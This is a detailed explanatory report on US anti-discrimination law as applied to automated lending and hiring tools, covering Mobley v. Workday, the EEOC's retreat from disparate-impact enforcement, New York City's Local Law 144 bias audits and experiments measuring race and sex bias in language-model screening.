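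The administration has a serious argument against that kind of adjustment, particularly if a lender applied it to approvals, but a much weaker one against asking a lender to drop an input that adds almost nothing to its predictions. The new Regulation B removes liability in both situations.

### What people can still sue over

A rejected tenant or mortgage applicant can bring the same claim that Mary Louis brought, since the Fair Housing Act covers both rentals and home loans. Neither HUD nor the president can take away a right that the Supreme Court has found in the statute. Courts still hear these cases. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026) mentions a recent Fourth Circuit decision that let a disparate-impact suit involving a credit union proceed. Plaintiffs generally have two years to sue under the Act.

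Disparate-impact claims are harder to bring over car loans, credit cards, student loans and most business loans. A borrower can still argue that ECOA itself covers disparate impact and that the CFPB has misread it. But Congress protected lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So even if the plaintiffs in Washington or Boston win, borrowers may still be unable to recover damages for what lenders did while the new rule was in force. Lenders in these markets therefore face little ECOA risk from using an untested model, unless someone can show intentional discrimination.

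Statistical evidence can still matter when disparate-impact claims are unavailable. When the Small Business Administration dropped disparate impact, it still allowed unequal outcomes to be used as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent* (2026). A lender would face questions about its intent if its own tests showed that a model was refusing qualified Black applicants and it kept using the model despite an inexpensive alternative. The drawback is that a lender can reduce this risk by not testing.

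State law fills part of the gap. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general published guidance affirming that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and other areas, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). An attorney general in one of those states could still bring a case like Earnest under state law. Elsewhere, borrowers' protection depends on whether their state recognises disparate impact in lending and has an official willing to pursue it.

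## Discrimination claims over hiring software

Disparate-impact law has a firmer basis in hiring than in lending. Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so no agency can remove it by rewriting a regulation, as the CFPB did with Regulation B. But rejected applicants face other obstacles. A software company may have screened them without their knowledge, and the employment statutes don't mention software companies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact complaints. Mobley v. Workday, a private lawsuit in San Francisco, has gone furthest in testing how the law applies to such cases.

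### What the three statutes forbid

Title VII forbids employers from refusing to hire people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids screening practices with a disparate impact, unless the employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the applicant can offer a less discriminatory alternative, as in housing, but wins only if the employer refuses to adopt it.

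Title VII generally requires a plaintiff to identify the practice that causes a disparity. But when nobody can separate the parts of a decision-making process for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could help people who challenge a model whose inputs interact, as they did in the model Dana's lender used.

Title VII also restricts how an employer can correct a disparity. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, sex or another trait it protects. An employer that finds a disparity can still drop an input from the software or change vendors.

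The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and its disparate-impact rule is weaker than Title VII's. The Supreme Court allowed employees to bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), but an employer can defeat them by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer does not have to show that the practice was necessary or that no better alternative existed.

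Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). The act's ban on refusing to hire someone because of age plainly covers applicants, but the clause that supports disparate-impact claims refers to an employer's treatment of "his employees". Congress added applicants to the matching clause of Title VII in 1972 but left the ADEA unchanged. The full federal appeals courts in Atlanta (2016) and Chicago (2019) concluded that applicants cannot use the ADEA clause, while a federal district court in California decided in 2017 that they can. A 55-year-old applicant in Chicago can therefore sue under the ADEA over an age limit, but not over software that happens to reject older people more often.

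The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gives an individual applicant the most protection. It forbids tests and selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related and necessary. One person can bring this claim without statistics about a group. For example, if an employer uses a computer game to score applicants' reaction speed for a job that requires no quick movements, a woman who does badly because she has limited use of her hands can challenge the test. She can also request a reasonable accommodation, such as a different test, which the employer must provide unless it would cause undue hardship. To request one, she has to know in advance what the software measures.

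| | Title VII | ADEA | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest employer it covers | 15 employees | 20 employees | 15 employees |
| Disparate-impact claims by applicants | Yes | Courts disagree | Yes, and one person's exclusion can be enough |
| What the employer must prove in defence | Job-relatedness and business necessity | A reasonable factor other than age | Job-relatedness and business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would have worked |
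| Right to a different test or process | Only for religious practice | No | Yes |

The ADA also bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before they make a job offer. A personality test could break this rule if it is meant to detect depression or another disorder.

### The EEOC's record

The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring involved very simple software. iTutorGroup recruited people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman discovered the rule when the company rejected her, then offered her an interview after she reapplied with only her date of birth changed. The company denied wrongdoing but settled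 in 2023 for $365,000, which went to the rejected applicants.

Legally, this was an ordinary case of disparate treatment, though many reports called it the EEOC's first AI discrimination case. Someone at the company had chosen an age limit, and the software applied it. The EEOC did not need statistics showing a discriminatory effect, and the company could not have argued that it relied on a factor other than age. The company would have broken the law in the same way if a clerk had applied the limit. The settlement offers little guidance on a model that learns from past hires to mark down traits correlated with age when no one chose that result.

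EEOC staff addressed such models in two nonbinding guidance documents. In May 2022 they explained how the ADA applies to hiring software. For example, a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment may unlawfully screen out someone who stopped working for medical treatment. They also warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" have usually tested it for bias by race and sex. Such tests reveal little about bias against people with disabilities, because disabilities differ from person to person.

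The second document, issued in May 2023, covered disparate impact under Title VII. The staff wrote that an employer can be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor assured the employer that it had no adverse impact. They treated the four-fifths rule as a rough guide that a court need not accept. They also warned that an employer could be liable if it considered a less discriminatory algorithm while developing a tool but did not adopt it.

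In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in the Workday case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls the agency's position on vendor liability novel.

In late January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the EEOC took both documents off its website. Trump also dismissed two Democratic commissioners, which left the agency without a quorum until October. In September, following Executive Order 14281, the EEOC told its field offices in an internal memo to close their remaining disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. The people who had filed them would get notices allowing them to sue on their own.

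Under this policy, the EEOC can still pursue an employer that writes an age limit into its software, because that is intentional discrimination. Someone screened out by a neutral-looking model can file a charge, but will probably get permission to sue without an investigation. The EEOC adopted the policy by memo, which a later chair could withdraw without the public process that a regulation requires. Anyone filing a charge should ask the local office how it now handles such claims.

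### What Mobley alleged

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and years of experience in finance, IT support and customer service. By his account, as set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to take in and screen applications, and every application had failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he said, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

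In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers he had applied to. He alleged that Workday's tools learned from biased data and reflected employers' prejudices, and that some applications required personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of Mobley's complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. Lin let him amend the complaint to argue that Workday was the employers' agent.

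### Why a vendor can count as an employer

On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin accepted the argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had already held that an outside company is liable if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. In one of these cases, a firm that ran a pension plan had allegedly used mortality tables that produced lower payments for women. Judge Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional function of employers, whether a person or a program does it. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this function. Workday had promised on its website to speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

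Workday argued that the word "agent" merely makes employers liable for what their agents do. It relied on a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision that refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Judge Lin replied that the earlier court had wanted to protect people with limited resources, whose employers controlled them closely and were liable anyway, and that these reasons did not apply to Workday.

She also tested the argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

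The ruling does not cover every software company. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Judge Lin also rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, a category the statutes cover separately. Employment agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

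Judge Lin's reasoning is open to challenge on one point. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the principal's control, but she treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold it liable. An appeals court that applied the ordinary definition might hesitate to call a company that sells similar software to thousands of employers the agent of each one. Under the decisions she followed, agency depends instead on what function the employer handed over, which suits the purpose of the statutes better.

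Judge Lin also let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She compared Mobley's record of rejections to a hundred similar, qualified people failing to get work from a single employer, with Workday as the common factor. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that its tools have unequal effects doesn't prove that a company intended them. Mobley may revive those claims if Workday's documents show that it did intend the unequal effects. These rulings assumed that his allegations were true.

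### The age collective

Under the ADEA, people who are "similarly situated" to a plaintiff can join the lawsuit, but each has to opt in. Courts in California decide whether people are similarly situated in two steps. The first step requires little more than plausible allegations, and passing it only means that the court sends potential members a notice. After the parties have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group, and the judge then examines the facts much more closely.

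Judge Lin issued the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) on 16 May 2025. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and that the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the application automatically.

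Workday replied that it does not recommend applicants, so the group had no members. Judge Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a "low" rating could amount to a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out what counts as one.

Workday also argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications. Judge Lin answered that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so even an applicant who would not have got the job can ask a court to stop the practice. Qualifications would matter later, when the court considered monetary relief for each person. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection during the period and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin held that the scale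 of the alleged discrimination was no reason to deny people notice of the case.

The judge has not allowed a class action, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* and several other reports describe her as having done so. A class action includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, and the plaintiffs must meet a stricter test, on which she has yet to rule.

### The rulings since

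In July 2025 Judge Lin held that the collective also includes applicants assessed by HiredScore, another maker of hiring software, which Workday had bought the year before. On 2 December 2025 she approved a plan for notifying applicants, according to Charap and Houri's running summary of the case (2023). KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join.

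On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the ADEA lets applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday mainly argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the Act to cover applicants, and that the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision had undermined the 2017 California ruling by ending deference to agencies. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, had urged the judge to follow the 2017 ruling. Judge Lin wrote that the 2017 court had not relied on deference and that a judge may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. She was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act protects applicants from disparate impact, although the EEOC had by then stopped pursuing such claims.

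The March ruling also dismissed, for the time being, the claim of Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that a screening tool could infer from an application that someone has cancer. The plaintiffs rewrote the claim around gaps in employment, medical leave and other patterns associated with treatment. The new claim resembles the EEOC's 2022 chatbot example.

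In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the next ruling, issued on 22 June 2026. Judge Lin allowed Hughes's new allegations because they fell within the permission she had given, without finding that the software detects illness. She rejected two additions that the plaintiffs had made without permission: a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff. She also let claims under California's employment-discrimination law proceed for people outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

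Workday then asked to immediately appeal the question about age claims to the Ninth Circuit. Judge Lin refused in early July because an appeal at that point would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" (quoted in Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with the courts in Chicago and Atlanta, the largest group of claimants could lose after years of litigation.

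The plaintiffs suing Workday asked for a class action in September 2026. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that they want separate subclasses for race, sex, age and disability, and that they say Workday's tools apply the same screening logic across its customers. An order of 7 October confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective.

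### Workday's defence

On 10 November, Workday opposed the class and asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so whether it acted as an agent would depend on the job. The dispute concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Most customers never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

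This argument draws on Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because thousands of local managers had decided their pay and promotions. The same opinion accepted that a biased test given to every applicant would justify a class. Workday's customers resemble Wal-Mart's managers to the extent that they configure the tools and override the results. If the same model scores applicants the same way for every employer that turns it on, the plaintiffs can compare it to the biased test. They would probably do better with a separate class for each feature than with one class covering all three.

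Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. This objection is serious because the definition requires that the AI scored them, but applicants cannot see their own scores. In 2025 the company confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed.

Its strongest evidence comes from the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that allowed the case to proceed in 2024, since a long run of rejections may only reflect how hard it is to get hired. The evidence does not show that the tools are fair, which would require comparing their results between groups.

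Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not made that comparison for age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. It says the expert has also given no opinion on what caused any disparity. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years. Without some such estimate, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove the age claim that the 15,000 people joined.

In its public defence, Workday told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. That may answer a charge of intentional discrimination, but not one of disparate impact. The company also says it tests its products for bias, and the results would bear directly on the case.

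### What no court has decided

Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, or that Workday was in fact any employer's agent. Judge Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. The losing side could ask the Ninth Circuit to review a decision on the class before trial, though the court could refuse.

Nobody has yet litigated whether the tools are justified either. Title VII requires a practice to be job-related for the position in question, and employers have used these features for thousands of different jobs. For most of those jobs, it is sensible to measure how well an applicant matches the skills in the posting. But Workday would need evidence that its ratings predict performance, and a vendor may not know how well its customers' hires performed. Workday could also argue that each job needs its own justification, which would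 again favour separate lawsuits.

Employers remain liable for discriminatory screening tools they choose to use. Mobley did not sue them, but the agency theory adds a defendant without excusing the employer. Bussing advises companies to check their hiring outcomes by protected group, but admits that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems."

### Who can bring a claim

An applicant generally has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days in states whose own agency enforces a similar law. Federal law does not require employers to tell applicants that software screened them. Mobley suspected it because a rejection arrived in the middle of the night, and the iTutorGroup applicant suspected it because she was offered an interview after reapplying with a more recent birth date. A vendor could remove the first clue by delaying its emails until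 morning. Without such a clue, few applicants would think to file a charge, especially if their application sits unread at the bottom of a ranked list.

Disabled applicants have to request an accommodation before or during the test, so those who don't know that a program will score their speech or timing lose the chance to ask for a different format as well as the chance to sue. The ADA has no general requirement that employers announce such tools, although Illinois and California have adopted their own rules on AI in hiring.

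The EEOC could get past much of this secrecy. It can demand an employer's records, and a commissioner can open a charge without waiting for an applicant to complain. Now that the agency has stopped disparate-impact work, private plaintiffs have to find the evidence themselves, and the likely awards are small. Title VII allows back pay in a disparate-impact case, but not distress or punitive damages. An applicant also has to show that they might have got the job. Few lawyers would pay a statistician to study a hiring model for one such client, so these cases depend on large groups. According to Infobae, Workday has asked Judge Lin, if she breaks up the age collective, to dismiss without prejudice the claims of those who joined, which would leave more than 15,000 people free to sue one at a time.

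## Bias audits and what they find

A rejected applicant almost never has the records needed to compare how a hiring tool treated men and women, or Black and white candidates. New York City tried to solve this with Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission the comparison and publish it. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

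### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in its 2023 rule to three situations:

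1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, including a human decision.

Under New York City's bias-audit law, an employer doesn't need an audit if its recruiters look at a score but give equal weight to an applicant's experience. Workday argues in Mobley that recruiters make the decisions. If that is true, many of its New York customers may fall outside the law.

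The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but only for people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can use AI to search a database of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply without being subject to the law. The job must also have some link to the city, such as an office there where the person works at least part of the time.

A covered employer must have the tool independently audited no more than a year before using it, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Fines for using an unaudited tool for a year could in theory exceed $500,000.

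The notice must also tell candidates how to ask for an alternative selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but the 2023 rule says that the law does not require employers to provide one. A candidate can insist on an alternative only under another law, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

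The employer is responsible for the audit, though the software vendor may arrange one for all its customers. An auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass, by the highest group's rate. The impact ratio is similar to the approval ratio in lending.

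For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. In both cases the auditor has to compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations such as Black women and Asian men.

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs through each of two tools. The figures are invented.

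| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail tool: applicants who pass | 200 (50%) | 160 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Scored tool: applicants above the median | 204 (51%) | 196 (49%) | 0.96 |
| Scored tool: applicants with the 80 highest scores | 56 (14%) | 24 (6%) | 0.43 |

The pass/fail tool has a ratio of 0.80, which is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The scored tool looks almost perfectly balanced in an audit because the city requires only the calculation in the second row. But an employer that interviews the 80 highest scorers will interview more than twice as many men as women.

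*Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the city's formulas, criticised the median comparison for this reason. An earlier draft of the rule had compared groups' average scores. The paper argued that neither method can reliably detect bias, because each ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. It found the same failure in data from a real recruitment tool. Auditors could largely avoid the problem by calculating the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses, which the rule allows because it sets only minimum requirements.

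Small groups also make the ratio unstable, as they did for the landlord with 20 applicants from each group. In the city's worked example, one more success among 17 Native American women would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

### What the audit leaves out

The department's 2023 guidance says that Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad audit result, but reminds them that other laws forbid discrimination. In an example from the rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and only 3 of the 12 Asian women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish those results, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

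The audit covers only race, ethnicity and sex, the categories in a workforce report that larger employers file with the EEOC, so it would not have measured the age disparity at issue in Mobley's collective. Disability is also missing and would be harder to add because, as EEOC staff explained in 2022, disabilities differ too much from person to person.

The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that scored applicants at random would produce impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample. At the Senate forum in 2023, Arvind Narayanan raised the concern that some products may not work for anybody. An employer defending against a disparate-impact claim has to prove that its test is job-related, and the audit provides no evidence of that.

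Missing demographic data can distort the ratios an auditor calculates. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. The auditor must report how many were left out, but the rule sets no limit on that number. If a tool rejects these applicants more often than others, the published ratios will not show it. The department forbids auditors to estimate race from names and addresses, a method that analysts of lending data use. The ban prevents errors from such estimates but leaves some employers without usable records.

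Employers with too little data of their own may rely on test data. The department's only standard for test data is that its source be disclosed. The auditor may also leave any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data out of the ratios. In the city's example, the auditor could leave out Native American applicants, though the summary would still have to give their numbers and selection rate.

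Pooled data creates another gap, because a vendor can combine records from many employers that need not be hiring for similar jobs. If one employer supplies 500 of 50,000 records, a severe disparity among its applicants will barely change the published ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not settle whether the audit should test the software alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process. They also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Two honest auditors could therefore publish quite different ratios for the same tool.

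### Who has complied

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use AI in hiring, and others may use it in a way the rule doesn't cover. Each employer decides whether the rule applies and does not have to publish that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that balanced, but an employer with a bad result can also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law never applied to it.

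One lawyer told ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* that several of his clients dropped their audits after the department changed the definition in April 2023, because they thought their recruiters were involved enough for the law not to apply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. By then about 25 companies had filed audits, and the city had brought no enforcement actions.

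The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaints line, and found that 75 percent of calls about hiring tools never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. In one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department relied on complaints to find violations but received very few. Because many calls never reached it and applicants were unlikely to know that an employer had skipped an audit, the low number of complaints is a poor measure of compliance.

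The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. No tribunal has ruled on them. The recheck did not cover companies that had published no audit.

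The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to look for violators before receiving complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, still expect firmer enforcement.

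A change of leadership makes that more likely. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau under Lina Khan, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. It advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools now. Local Law 144 already allows the department to look for violators, so Levine could end its refusal to do so without a change in the law.

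### Experiments on matched applications

A gap between groups in an audit may come from the tool or from differences between the applicants. To tell which, researchers give a model the same application several times and change only a detail that suggests race or sex, usually the name. If the result changes, that detail caused it. Economists have long used the same method, the correspondence experiment, to study human recruiters.

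The largest recent test, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025), used five language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. Among candidates with similar experience, education and skills, the models tended to score women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If white men passed at a rate of 50 percent and Black men at 47 percent, the impact ratio would be 0.94, and a bias audit would not flag the difference. But among 100,000 Black male applicants, 3,000 fewer would pass than if they passed at the same rate as white men.

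Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a bias in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones. Telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The models also inferred race from clues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Neutralising the models' internal patterns that represent race and sex usually reduced the gap to below 1 percent.

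Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time. They also tended to favour whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias an employer would miss by checking only for race and sex.

Earlier experiments had mostly found bias against groups that have historically faced discrimination. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. Across more than 500 CVs and a similar number of job descriptions, the models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and women's names in only 11 percent. In lending, *Measuring and Mitigating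 Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price, Stein and colleagues, 2024) varied the race and credit score on real mortgage applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, who needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Simply instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

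The direction of bias therefore varies between studies, so there is no reliable general answer about which group AI hiring tools favour. Part of the explanation is that the researchers tested different technologies. The models in Wilson and Caliskan's study measured similarity between texts, so associations in the training text could affect the ranking directly. Developers train chat models further on how to respond to people, and that training may have overcorrected for race or sex. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments isolated it.

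Audit results can also depend on whether the model scores one CV at a time, chooses between two, or accepts a tenth of the pool. Karvonen and Marks showed that a few lines of company background can be enough to create a gap between groups. Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest class and age. Some names are much rarer than others in the training text, which Wilson and Caliskan found affected the results.

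A vendor therefore cannot prove its tool is fair by citing a test of the underlying model. An employer also cannot assume that last year's audit still holds after someone rewrites the prompt or replaces the model. The city requires an annual audit but does not specify when an updated tool counts as a new one.

A bias in favour of women or Black applicants is also unlawful. Title VII protects everyone from discrimination because of race or sex, and in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that white and heterosexual plaintiffs do not face a higher burden of proof than others. The impact ratio works in both directions because it compares each group with the group that did best.

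### What an audit can prove in court

A good ratio is some evidence in an employer's favour, but it does not make the employer immune from liability. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), Black employees had failed a written promotion test much more often than white employees. The state then promoted enough of the Black employees who passed to make the overall result favourable to Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because each person who failed had lost an opportunity to compete. An employer whose audit covers its whole hiring process could likewise be liable if one tool within it disproportionately screens out a protected group.

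Most plaintiffs lack evidence when they file a complaint. A published table showing that a tool passes Black women at half the rate of white men could make the complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the tool had that effect on the employer's own applicants, which a vendor's pooled figures might not show. The employer could then argue that the tool is job-related.

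The risk is larger under New York law. In December 2025 the state added disparate impact to its Human Rights Law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers against using a tool after an audit shows that it harms a protected group, and against using one without testing it.

An impact ratio may not be enough evidence to justify an employer's attempt to correct a disparity. In Ricci v. DeStefano, the firefighters' exam case, the Supreme Court said that a significant statistical disparity alone was far from the strong evidence an employer needs before it discards test results because of race. The employer would also need evidence that the test was not job-related or that the employer had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The city's audit covers neither issue.

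### The fear of creating evidence

Companies worry, with some reason, that testing their own software will produce the evidence that defeats them in court. The city requires firms to publish a summary of the audit, and a plaintiff can usually demand the data behind it. Attorney-client privilege covers a company's conversations with its lawyer, but not the facts discussed. Work-product protection covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, which is hard to claim for an audit that the law requires every year. Most federal courts have refused to recognise a general privilege for honest self-criticism.

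DLA Piper suggests that outside counsel carry out a privileged review of existing audits. This can protect the lawyers' advice about what went wrong, but it does not make the original results secret. An employer that relies on the review in court to show good faith may lose the privilege.

Lenders have a narrow protection that employers lack. ECOA and the Fair Housing Act make the results of a lender's self-test privileged if the lender finds a possible violation and takes appropriate corrective action. Under Regulation B, the test must create information that the lender could not get from its existing loan files, so a statistical study of past approvals does not qualify. A matched experiment like Bowen's might qualify, because it creates new applications to see how the model responds. But Congress wrote these provisions in 1996, before lenders used language models, and a lender that assumes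 courts will extend them to such tests is taking a risk.

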